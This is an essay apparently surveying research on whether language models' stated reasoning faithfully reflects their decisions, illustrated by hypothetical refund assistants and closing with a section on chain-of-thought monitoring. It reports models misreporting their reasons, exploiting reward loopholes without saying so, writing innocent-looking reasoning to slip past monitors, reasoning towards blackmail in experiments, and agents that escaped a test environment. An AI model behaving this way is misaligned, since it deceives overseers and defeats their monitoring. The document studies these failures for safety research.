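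An outside predictor can sometimes match the accuracy of a model's reports about itself without seeing the model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which Llama models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input did at least as well. When the researchers scrambled the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the more common label. The models could therefore have been predicting the labels from the text rather than from their own activations.

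### Accurate reports and working reasons

Even perfect scores on these tests would not show that the reported considerations worked as reasons. If the line-counting assistant has just enough lines to approve, deleting the line about the crack will stop it from approving. This result will match the assistant's report that the crack carried great weight, even though the crack mattered only because it added a line to the count.

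The condo experiment provides better evidence because the attributes take different values and the choices shift with them. If the model chooses a condo for Macbeth more often when the ceilings are lower, the height itself probably affects the choice. But this evidence comes entirely from the choices, and would be just as good if the model had reported nonsense. It also shows only what affects the choices overall, not the steps by which a ceiling height leads to a particular choice.

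A correct report of an injected concept shows that the model registered a state, but not that the state favoured anything or that the model decided on it. In the "bread" test, the model claimed a decision that wasn't its own. In the number game, the models either had made no choice that they could report or could read their choice from the text.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for computation that the network uses both to make a decision and to report on it. This would be better evidence of self-access than accuracy alone, because a lucky guess can be accurate without any shared computation. But the line-counting assistant could pass this test by using its line count both to approve the refund and to tell the customer that she had a strong case.

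## Using several tests to tell the failures apart

A misreport, a deviant decision and an outside influence can all produce the same experimental result. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models whether one thing was longer, later or further south than another, and in a separate conversation asked the same question with the two things swapped. They planted no hints. Each model answered each question ten times, reasoning in writing before it said yes or no. A model that really compares the two things should say yes to one question and no to the other, but models sometimes gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly each time.

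For example, the Ajay River is in India, north of the equator, and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, south of it. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river lies south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In many of those 126, the reason given in the chain of thought was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

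The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model got one right at least 50 percentage points more often than the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 per cent across all questions of that kind, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. Of 4,834 pairs, 2.17 per cent met these conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49 per cent. These models are several generations old, so the pattern matters more than the rates.

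A workshop version of the paper by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) reported much higher rates of 16.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0 for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3 for DeepSeek R1. The current figures are 1.84 (without extended thinking), 0.49 and 0.37. The main change was a stricter filter for ambiguous questions, since two yes answers don't contradict each other if both can be true. One of the researchers checked a sample of the remaining pairs by hand and found about 2 per cent still ambiguous. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's entire rate, though there is no evidence that the ambiguous pairs are the ones it failed.

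### Three ways to say no twice

A misreport could produce this result if the model had an unstated reason for both answers. Suppose a model says no whenever it can't confirm a statement. Doubt is then its reason both times, and a chain of thought that argues from geography misreports it. Some evidence fits this. When Arcuschin and colleagues let models answer "N/A", the rate fell from 2.17 to 1.03 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.49 to 0.06 per cent for ChatGPT-4o. But it only fell to 12.81 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so hidden doubt can't be the whole explanation.

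As an example of a deviant decision, suppose that writing out any two latitudes tips the model towards answering no, whatever their values. The latitudes of the river and the salt flat support the answer that the river is not further south, and they cause that answer, but not because of their values. The model's correct answer is therefore deviantly formed. Its wrong answer about the salt flat is not deviantly formed, strictly speaking, because the latitudes don't support it. Anyone looking for deviance in these data should therefore examine the correct answers as well as the contradictions. Nobody has shown that any model decides this way.

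The outside influence would be a leaning towards "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models given questions in English leaned towards "no" whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Arcuschin and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B before it started reasoning. The best probe predicted how often the model would say yes to a type of question, including types left out of the probe's training, and accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation. This suggests that some of the leaning exists before the reasoning starts. But the probe predicts a leaning for a whole type of question, and the researchers didn't alter the leaning to see whether the answers changed.

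A leaning could also act through the facts the model recalls. Gemini 1.5 Pro said both that *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and that it is shorter. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages throughout, but gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten answers to one question and about 600 in all ten answers to the other. If the leaning affected which page count the model recalled, and the model then compared the two books' counts, each answer rests on the reasons in its chain, so this would be nudged reasoning with no misreport.

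Arcuschin and colleagues mention that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, even if the model has no preferred answer. They argue against this partly because some models changed their arguments without changing their facts. In the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, this happened in a median of 18 per cent of those pairs. Varying recall can't explain these cases, but it might explain many of the others. The researchers say they measure "behavioural" faithfulness, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of what happens inside the model.

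### A table of predictions

Further tests could separate the explanations for the behavior of four refund assistants that have each approved 100 requests like the one for the lamp, after listing five facts on five lines. The first applies the shop's rule and cites the damage and the date. The second also applies the rule but says it approved because the customer has shopped there for nine years. The third approves because its list has five lines, and the fourth because "approve" comes before "refuse" on the form it fills in, but both cite the damage and the date.

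For each request, an experimenter edits a fact everywhere it appears (the message, the order record and the assistant's list) and asks for the decision again. Three of the assistants cite the damage as their reason, and the one that misreports cites the nine years of custom. To reverse the cited reason, the experimenter changes "cracked" to "intact", or "nine years" to "nine days". All the counts in the table are invented, and they assume that about 3 decisions in 100 change by chance without any edit.

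| Test | Sound decision, truly reported | Sound decision, misreported | Deviant decision | Outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited reason: decisions that change | 96 | 3 | 95 | 4 |
| Reverse it, keeping length and form: decisions that change | 97 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Reword it: decisions that change | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Change an uncited factor: decisions that change | 4 (nine years to nine days) | 96 (cracked to intact) | 95 (two other lines joined into one) | 94 ("refuse" put first) |
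| Ask for the basis: answers that name the damage and the date | 97 | 3 | 98 | 97 |

The sound, truthful assistant changes its decision when the reason it cites is removed or reversed, and hardly ever otherwise. With the line-counting assistant, removing the reason changes 95 decisions but reversing it changes only 3, and this gap is the sign of deviant formation.

The misreporting assistant and the one that picks the first option look alike in the top three rows, since neither uses the reason it cites. They differ in the uncited factor that changes their decisions. For the misreporting assistant this is the crack, which favours a refund under the shop's rule, and for the other it is the order of the options, which is irrelevant to whether a refund is due. To confirm that the misreporting assistant's hidden basis is sound, the experimenter also needs to remove, reverse and reword the mention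 of the crack. Removal and reversal should each change nearly all the decisions, and rewording almost none.

Rewording doesn't separate any of these four assistants, but it would catch one that approves whenever the word "cracked" appears. Like a sound assistant, that one would refuse if the word were removed or changed to "intact". But it would also refuse if "the base is cracked" were changed to "the base has a crack in it", which shouldn't affect the decision.

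Asking for the basis gives almost the same result for three of the four, so the answer alone can't show that anything is wrong. The experimenter still has to ask, because an answer is a misreport only if it conflicts with the other rows. The answers also need careful scoring, since Young's two scoring methods disagreed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) adds that the choice of classifier can reverse the ranking of models. An experimenter should therefore decide beforehand what counts as naming a reason.

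Arcuschin and colleagues reverse questions, which is close to the reversal test in the table. If the model's answer doesn't change, that is evidence against a sound, truthfully reported comparison. But the predictions for the other three columns, 4, 3 and 5 changes, are too close to tell apart.

### How reliable the tests are

Real tests rarely give counts as clean as these. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked seven common tests on models whose reasons they had tried to control. They might give one copy of a model the false information that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy that London is. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because Berlin is" is faithful only to the first copy. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one, so they measured

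D = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

Every test, including the four that Lanham and colleagues had used, often failed to beat the random baseline of 0.5. Tests that measured how much the probability of an answer changed did better than those that only recorded whether the answer itself changed.

That is discouraging, but the main experiments used two fairly small models, put the false information in the prompt, and paired it with explanations the researchers had generated separately. A low score could mean that the test is poor, or that the model hadn't based its answer on the planted fact. Other questions in this research show how easily a model can reach the same answer in different ways. A model completing "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ..." can get to France by using the fact that both cities are capitals, or just that each is in its country.

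### Causes that hide each other

An assistant can also have two sufficient reasons. Suppose it applies the shop's rule correctly but also believes, wrongly, that anyone who has been a customer for more than five years qualifies. Removing both the crack and the customer's nine years might change 96 decisions in 100, while removing only the crack might change 4 and removing only the nine years might change 3. If we only removed them one at a time, it would look as though neither mattered and something outside the reasons was at work.

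The remedy is to change factors together, but this soon requires many tests. Ten candidate factors make 45 pairs, and changing pairs isn't enough if there are three sufficient causes. It helps to start with the factors that favour the decision and those the assistant cites.

Experiments on real models show that removing the chain of thought is an unreliable test on its own, because an answer that stays the same without it is weak evidence that the chain was misleading. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models and found that removing the chain changed the more faithful model's answers less, when it should have changed them more, possibly because the prompt was enough to support those answers. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful chains mostly on questions about which a model had weak initial beliefs, whereas answers that stayed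 the same with and without a chain came mostly from strong beliefs.

A removed reason can also come back. If an experimenter deletes a sentence from a chain and lets the model continue, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later, and the deletion will seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues dealt with this in their blackmail experiment by using two measures:

importance = D_KL(outcomes when a different sentence replaces this one ‖ outcomes with it)

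importance++ = D_KL(outcomes when nothing like it appears from there on ‖ outcomes with it)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. On the simpler measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. Only the stricter one showed the greater effect of sentences about plans. However, the stricter measure keeps only the runs in which the idea stayed absent, and those runs may differ from the others in further ways.

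### Edits that the model would never write

An edit to a model's reasoning may have little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and the like into reasoning chains that were heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains mostly had almost no effect on the outcome. The researchers then had the model generate many possible sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some target meanings the blackmail or whistleblowing stopped altogether.

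If the experimenter reverses the fact about the crack only in the refund assistant's list, a sound decision could look deviant, because the customer's message would still describe the damage. The experimenter can avoid this conflict by editing the message and the record, then letting the assistant write a new list. But only lists of equal length should be compared, or the number of lines will vary along with the facts.

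A model might also notice the edit and behave differently because it suspects a test. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this in four recent open models. The models detected edits no better than chance when they weren't warned that someone might have edited their chains. When warned, they did only modestly better, and often not significantly better, even when the researchers had deleted half the chain. They detected changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own.

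When told that one step had changed, models identified a reworded or deleted step less than 10 per cent of the time, but an irrelevant inserted step 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of the time. So rewording seems fairly safe, but adding irrelevant remarks, such as ones about the weather, may not be. Reversal is less certain because Napa and colleagues didn't test it, and they cite earlier informal work in which models were more likely to notice edits that affected their decisions. A model can also ignore an odd sentence without reporting tampering, so these results don't remove the problem that Macar and colleagues found.

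### From many refunds to one

Suppose the tests are free of errors and show that 97 of 100 decisions follow the condition of the item. This shows that the assistant generally responds to damage, but not that the customer with the lamp got her refund because of the crack. Similarly, Davidson's driver may raise his arm to signal at 97 of 100 turns, yet have raised it at this particular turn to greet a friend.

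Arcuschin and colleagues define unfaithfulness for a pair of questions, and say that each chain of thought in an unfaithful pair may look coherent on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the salt flat were inconsistent with its answers about the river, but this doesn't identify which of the 400 chains misstated their basis. The classification of pairs is also somewhat unstable. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question from eight of the models, about 76 per cent of the pairs they had counted as unfaithful still met the definition.

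An experimenter can learn more about her case by testing her request alone, running it 100 times with a cracked base and 100 times with an intact one. If nearly all the decisions match the condition of the base, the general finding applies to her request, though perhaps not to the run that produced her refund. To examine that run, a researcher with access to the weights could recreate the assistant's internal state by feeding it exactly the text it had before it decided. Changing only the part of that state that represents the crack would show how much the probability of approval depended on it. But if that probability was 70 per cent, her refund was still partly due to chance.

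### Behaviour and internal evidence

This last test needs access to the network's internals, whereas the table needs only decisions and explanations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that interpretation should start from what models do in many different settings. They criticise studies that find an internal state and then check it against a list of features of beliefs, desires or intentions, saying that this method can't rule out rival descriptions of the state.

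One of their examples is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, meaning treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A clerk may not believe a customer who says a lamp arrived broken, but accept the claim because arguing over £20 isn't worth it. Finding "the lamp is cracked" marked as true with a probe would be consistent with either attitude. One could tell them apart by raising the stakes, say to a £2,000 chandelier, and checking whether the clerk still treats the damage as settled.

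They draw an analogy to neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued for a similar order of work. Scientists had applied electrical signals to the whole body of weakly electric fish and mapped the responses. Watching the fish hunt showed that prey signals reach a much smaller part of the body, and when scientists applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

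Friedman and Duede also recommend *severe* tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. By that standard, removing the cited reason is a bad test of whether a decision is sound, because the line-counting assistant passes it 95 times in 100. Reversing the reason, with rewording as a check, is a much more severe test and needs no access to the network's internals. So Friedman and Duede seem largely right about the formation of decisions. Their objection to ascribing beliefs also does not count against the narrower claim that a representation of the crack affected the refund.

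Their case is weaker for reports. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but the answer can't confirm this because every correct method of adding gives 95. Patterns of error might reveal the method, but if a model makes no errors, we can only examine its internals. They cite experiments by Geng and colleagues in which reading and debating changed both the opinions that models stated and the actions they chose. This is useful to know before deploying a model, and finding it didn't require examining a model's internals. But it doesn't show that the models based their actions on their stated opinions, since the same conversation could have changed each separately.

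*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues, to the contrary, that human judgements of whether a chain is faithful may be unsound while so little of a model's internal processing is visible. It measures how much of the original answer's probability a set of internal features restores, and its chosen set restored noticeably more than the same number of random features. But showing that features matter to an answer doesn't establish what they represent, so Friedman and Duede's worry about rival descriptions still applies.

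*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no measure of faithfulness can serve as a gold standard, because researchers lack the true account of a model's reasoning to check it against. It therefore recommends using several. But several behavioural tests can all miss the same thing, such as an uncited factor that nobody thought to vary. A probe might suggest that factor, for example by predicting approval from the order of the options before the assistant has read the complaint. The experimenter could then put "refuse" first and see whether the refunds stop.

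Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing and want to combine them with behavioural tests. They admit that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and that a model might act differently if it detects that someone is observing it. The table's tests are a sensible first step for the refund assistant, because they need few resources and bear directly on who gets a refund. Internal evidence is most useful when two sufficient causes may be masking each other, when the explanation describes steps that leave no trace in the decision, or when a customer disputes a particular refusal.

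## What each failure means for trusting stated reasoning

Most people who read an assistant's explanation will act on it without ever running tests like these. A shop manager might use it to predict which requests the assistant will approve next week, check whether a refund was justified, correct the assistant, or work out who should answer for a mistake. Deviant formation and misreports interfere with these uses in different ways.

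### Predicting new decisions

Suppose the manager is trying out the line-counting assistant, which approves at five lines but cites the damage and the date, and the misreporting assistant, which credits every refund to the customer's loyalty. She believes both explanations and uses them to predict four new decisions:

| New request | Shop's rule | Line-counting assistant: predicted | Line-counting assistant: actual | Misreporting assistant: predicted | Misreporting assistant: actual |
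|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lamp, 10 days, new customer, three lines | Refund | Refund | Refusal | Refusal | Refund |
| Intact lamp, 10 days, nine-year customer, six lines | Refusal | Refusal | Refund | Refund | Refusal |
| Cracked lamp, 45 days, nine-year customer, four lines | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refund | Refusal |
| Cracked lamp, 10 days, nine-year customer, six lines | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refund |

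Using the explanations, she predicts two of the line-counting assistant's decisions correctly and only one of the misreporting assistant's, so the better assistant looks worse. If she uses the shop's rule instead, she gets all four of the misreporting assistant's decisions right, but still only two of the line-counting assistant's. Other requests would give other scores, but the rule would always predict the misreporting assistant's decisions. She can therefore do without that assistant's explanations, because the rule is a better way to predict what it does. Neither the rule nor the explanation works for the line-counting assistant, and she would have to find out that it counts lines.

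She may not notice for a long time, because her predictions are correct as long as people with good claims write long messages. Then the shop replaces its free-text box with a form that asks six questions. Every list now has at least six lines, so the line-counting assistant refunds everybody, while the misreporting assistant behaves as before.

### Checking whether a decision was justified

A reviewer checks the refund that the line-counting assistant approved for the lamp with the cracked base. She sees the crack in the photograph, confirms the 12 days in the order record, and reads the rule. Everything in the explanation is true and relevant, and the rule requires a refund. She passes the decision, and in one sense she should, because the shop owed the customer the money. But although her check shows that there were good grounds for the refund, it doesn't show that the assistant approved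 it on those grounds.

If the misreporting assistant had approved the same refund and cited the customer's loyalty, she would find that the shop makes no exceptions for loyal customers, mark the refund as an error, and perhaps ask for the money back. Checking explanations against the rule therefore leads her to accept the deviant decision and reject the sound one.

How much this matters depends on what the reviewer can check. A mathematical proof is no worse if its author found the theorem by luck, because a reader can follow every line. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a medical example in which a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explain it with textbook medicine. The explanation could still help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, though they warn that it may also encourage too much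 trust and hide systematic errors. The doctor can check that the symptoms fit the disease, but she can't tell from the text whether the model would have changed its diagnosis if the symptoms had been different. She needs to know that before relying on the model for the next patient.

The choice of cases to review also matters. The line-counting assistant wrongly refuses people with cracked lamps who write briefly and wrongly refunds people with intact lamps who write at length. The wrong refusals are visible in the log, where a short list of good reasons for a refund ends in a refusal, and those customers will complain. Most people who get money they weren't owed won't complain, so a shop that reviews only complaints will underestimate the problem. A shop that reviews only refunds to customers who qualified will miss it altogether.

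### Correcting mistakes and holding someone to account

A manager who repeatedly reads messages that give loyalty as the reason for a refund may tell the misreporting assistant never to make exceptions for loyal customers. The same people will still get refunds, because loyalty was never the reason. She might conclude that the assistant is ignoring her instructions and replace it, even though it was applying the rule correctly.

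Barez and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the car's stated reasoning is "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe that text will look for the wrong fault. Unlike the refund decision, the car's decision is unsound, but in both cases the misreport leads people to fix the wrong thing.

With a deviantly formed decision, even a well-aimed correction can fail. Suppose the shop shortens its limit from 30 days to 10. The misreporting assistant starts refusing 12-day complaints, whatever it tells the customers, but the line-counting assistant keeps approving them if the list is long enough. The manager can at least learn something from those refunds, because they now contradict the rule.

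Customers need explanations to challenge decisions. If the assistant refuses a refund because it judged the lamp undamaged, but says the complaint came too late, the customer will send proof of the delivery date and get a second refusal. If the line-counting assistant refuses her because her message was short, her appeal may well succeed because it makes the list longer. Everyone involved will then think her evidence persuaded the assistant.

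O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. In the shop's case, the two failures make people answerable for different things. The shop has to answer for telling customers something untrue in the loyalty messages, and whoever wrote the instruction to make customers feel valued may be partly to blame. With the line-counting, the shop has to answer for using an assistant that doesn't apply its rule, and the people to question are those who trained and tested the assistant.

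Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a standard we don't apply to clerks, who also give reasons that aren't their real ones. First, in critical fields we can check people's accounts against documents and licences, whereas people often use chains of thought without any such check. Second, training can teach a model, deliberately or not, to keep its objectives out of its text. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that nobody may inspect a person's mind. The first reason applies only partly to the shop, which has an order record to check. But the record can only confirm the facts about the lamp, which both assistants got right.

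### From unfaithful reasoning to distrust

People often move from evidence of unfaithful reasoning to the conclusion that a model's decisions deserve no trust. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The model's stated reasoning misdescribes how it made its decision.
2. If stated reasoning misdescribes how a model made a decision, the decision does not follow the considerations that would justify it.
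3. We should not trust decisions that do not follow the considerations that would justify them.
4. Therefore, we should not trust the model's decision.

The argument is valid. The first premise is true of both assistants and the third is hard to dispute, but the second holds only when a decision is deviantly formed. The line-counting assistant's decision doesn't follow the crack and the date, while the misreporting assistant's does, even though its explanation is just as false.

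Even in the deviant case, the false explanation isn't what makes the decision untrustworthy. If the assistant admitted that it decided by counting lines, the first premise would be false, but the shop would still have just as much reason to distrust its refunds.

A more cautious person might treat the second premise as a rule of thumb. Deviant decisions nearly always come with misreports, so a misreport should raise our suspicion. Suppose that 10 per cent of decisions are deviantly formed, that models misreport 95 per cent of those, and that they also misreport 30 per cent of sound decisions. Then

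P(deviant | misreport) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.26

With these invented figures, finding a misreport raises the chance of deviance from 10 to 26 per cent. That is a good reason to test the assistant, but not to stop using it. The more often models misreport sound decisions, the weaker a misreport is as evidence of deviance. Such misreports may be common if models learn to explain themselves by imitating human explanations, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest for addition.

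A weaker conclusion is that a misreport doesn't support trusting a decision, though other evidence might. This seems right for both failures when we rely on the explanation as a report. If we can check the explanation as an argument, it may still show that the outcome was correct.

### Barez, nostalgebraist and METR

Barez and colleagues defend something close to the weaker conclusion. They claim that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's behaviour without further verification, but they recommend that people keep using chains for communication and monitoring. They worry that researchers skip the verification. They collected 1,000 papers about chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify them from excerpts. In 21.7 per cent, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40 per cent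 for medicine (14 of 35 papers) and 38 per cent for autonomous systems (14 of 37). They say reliance is greater in high-stakes fields generally, but they had only 13 papers on law and finance, 3 of which relied on the chain, and that is too few to show anything.

In their 2025 definition of faithfulness, Barez and colleagues required explanations to be procedurally correct as well as accurate. An admission that the assistant counts lines would have been unfaithful, because counting lines is a bad procedure. In the 2026 version, they say that sound reasoning is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they still list soundness among the conditions they call jointly necessary. Another of those conditions is causal relevance, which a step lacks if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The line-counting assistant's chain fails this condition,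 because changing "cracked" to "intact" doesn't change the answer. Barez and colleagues can therefore detect both failures, but they call both unfaithfulness.

They separate cases by what a reader can still conclude from the chain of thought. They call a chain that rationalises a planted hint actively misleading. A chain containing an error that the model corrected without saying so is partially useful, because the answer is right even if the stated reasoning is wrong. A chain that hides a shortcut is useful once somebody has validated it, because it is "lossy, not false". They put Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 in this last group, which seems too generous, because the account includes carrying the 1 and the tracing didn't find that step.

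The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that researchers were drawing too much from such results. Suppose an experimenter takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". "French" would be correct, but a test that corrupts a chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes would score you as unfaithful for saying it. The blogger later withdrew part of the post's account of the experiments by Turpin and colleagues but kept its overall conclusions.

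The example is a good defence of decisions that don't depend on a corrupted chain. It doesn't show that the uncorrupted chain is an accurate report, and nostalgebraist doesn't claim that it always is. The post also argues that when a problem needs many dependent steps, a model has to pass its intermediate results through the words it writes, so the words should reveal a good deal about the computation. But the text carries a list's length as well as its meaning, and the post accepts that in principle an answer could depend on a chain in some unexpected way, such as through a hidden code. Assuming good faith and reading the chain, as the post advises, is therefore a sensible way to find out what a model considered, but it can't show whether the model counted lines.

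In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad, which a model uses when a task is too complex to do without one, rather than as a narrative of its reasoning. Its researchers gave three models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten. Each problem came with a clue to the answer, which was always a whole number, so the models had almost no chance of guessing it. Some of the 131 clues contained the answer, while others required the models to work it out. One, for example, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of mock Latin.

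When a model couldn't understand the clue without writing a chain, the chain nearly always showed how the model had used the clue. Among 21,272 such attempts, METR found three in which the chain plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This standard is looser than faithfulness. In one of METR's made-up examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this chain as faithful in the relaxed sense because it includes all the arithmetic, even though the dream is an invented reason and the chain therefore misreports where the sum came from.

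METR also asked another model to judge from the chain and the answer whether a clue had been used, without showing it the clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the cases where one had been used, and about 99 per cent even when the clues were so simple that the models had no need to write about them. The detector could use the chain without assuming it was accurate, so even a false report of reasons can be useful evidence about a decision.

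The design of the problems limits how far this result carries over to the refund assistant. If a model that can't solve a problem answers 4,056, it must have used the content of the clue, since a clue that merely made the prompt longer would not produce that number. Asking for one number out of thousands therefore largely rules out deviant formation. A refund decision has only two possible outcomes, so an assistant can easily reach the right one in the wrong way.

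The other limit is that misconduct is usually rare. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because otherwise they mostly ignored them. Its detector also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the chains written without a clue. If only one chain in 1,000 involved the behaviour that a developer was looking for, then

share of alarms that are genuine = (0.001 × 0.993) / (0.001 × 0.993 + 0.999 × 0.038) ≈ 0.025

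About 39 alarms in 40 would be false. A developer can set a detector to raise fewer alarms, but will then miss more.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles suggest. Barez and colleagues are mostly concerned with people who treat a chain of thought as the explanation of a decision, and METR with people who search it for signs of particular behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The latter recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring while accepting that it will miss some misbehaviour.

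### Training better decisions and training better reports

To fix the line-counting assistant, a developer could train it on pairs of requests that have the same length and layout but differ in one fact that matters, such as whether the lamp is cracked or whether the complaint came after 12 days or 42. The developer would reward a refund for one request and a refusal for the other. An assistant that counts lines would treat both alike and get only one right, so it would score 50 per cent on these pairs even if counting lines had worked for 95 per cent of ordinary requests. Adding pairs that differ in length or wording but call for the same decision would also discourage it from relying on those features.

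This training would not improve the misreporting assistant, which already gets every pair right. The developer rewards only decisions, so the assistant can go on crediting loyalty. In a real case that Zaman and Srivastava mention, Karvonen and Marks (2025) reduced racial and gender bias in hiring decisions by removing demographic information from models' internal representations. A method like that can make the decisions fairer without making the explanations more accurate.

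The misreporting assistant needs training on accurate reports, like the training that improved the models' descriptions of their own preferences in the study by Plunkett and colleagues. The developer has to know the real basis of each decision to reward the right explanation. If such training worked on the line-counting assistant, the manager would learn that it counts lines and know what to fix, but its refund decisions would not improve.

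Fixing one failure can sometimes help with the other by luck. The line-counting assistant has always cited the damage and the date, so once training on pairs makes it decide on those facts, its old explanation becomes true. But a developer can't count on this, and some training could do harm. If the developer penalises any mismatch between explanations and decisions, the misreporting assistant can remove the mismatch by no longer citing loyalty, or by starting to grant refunds for it, which would make its explanations accurate but its decisions worse.

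Attempts to train for faithfulness have had mixed results. According to Barez and colleagues, Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistencies during training, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that didn't reflect what caused their answers. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned planted hints 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues found that training models to make better use of their chains of thought raised faithfulness a little and then stopped helping. When they trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score, the models learned to exploit it but in most cases almost never mentioned doing so.

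Developers may be tempted to train models to mention hints because such mentions are easy to score. Zaman and Srivastava warn that this might end up teaching models to mention hints instead of reporting the factors behind their decisions. A model could learn to write "a professor suggested B" whenever a professor appears in the prompt, even when the suggestion made no difference. They also discuss a method by Turpin and colleagues (2025) that trains models to admit when they exploit a flaw in their reward. The tests closely resembled the training, so it is unclear how widely models would make such admissions in other situations.

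Rewarding chains of thought for looking harmless is even riskier. According to Barez and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found that when a monitor's judgement of the chain was part of the reward, models learned to write innocent-looking text while continuing the harmful strategy. The developer has to score explanations against evidence about the decision rather than a reader's impression.

Barez and colleagues propose aiming first for a "causal" chain, one whose steps correspond to internal activity that measurably affects later steps and the answer. They suggest training a separate verifier model to distinguish such chains from plausible ones whose steps had no effect. The verifier would catch chains that merely accompany a decision, but not the line-counting assistant, because every line on its list affects the answer. To catch it, the verifier would also need training examples in which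 a step affects the answer regardless of the step's content.

### How far developers rely on chains of thought

Developers rely on chains of thought mainly to catch misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, typically, one advanced model reviews another's actions along with the reasoning text the second model uses to plan them.

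According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its model GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all of Astra's internal activity, including its chains of thought, and all external use in which Astra operates software tools. OpenAI treats alignment (getting the model to behave as intended) as the main way to prevent misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. It reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

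Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several kinds of monitoring that OpenAI had in place by October. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript. OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the record of an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the chains of thought contributed.

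In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) called monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It said that OpenAI had so far relied partly on chains of thought to monitor its models, and expected this to become harder as models grow more capable.

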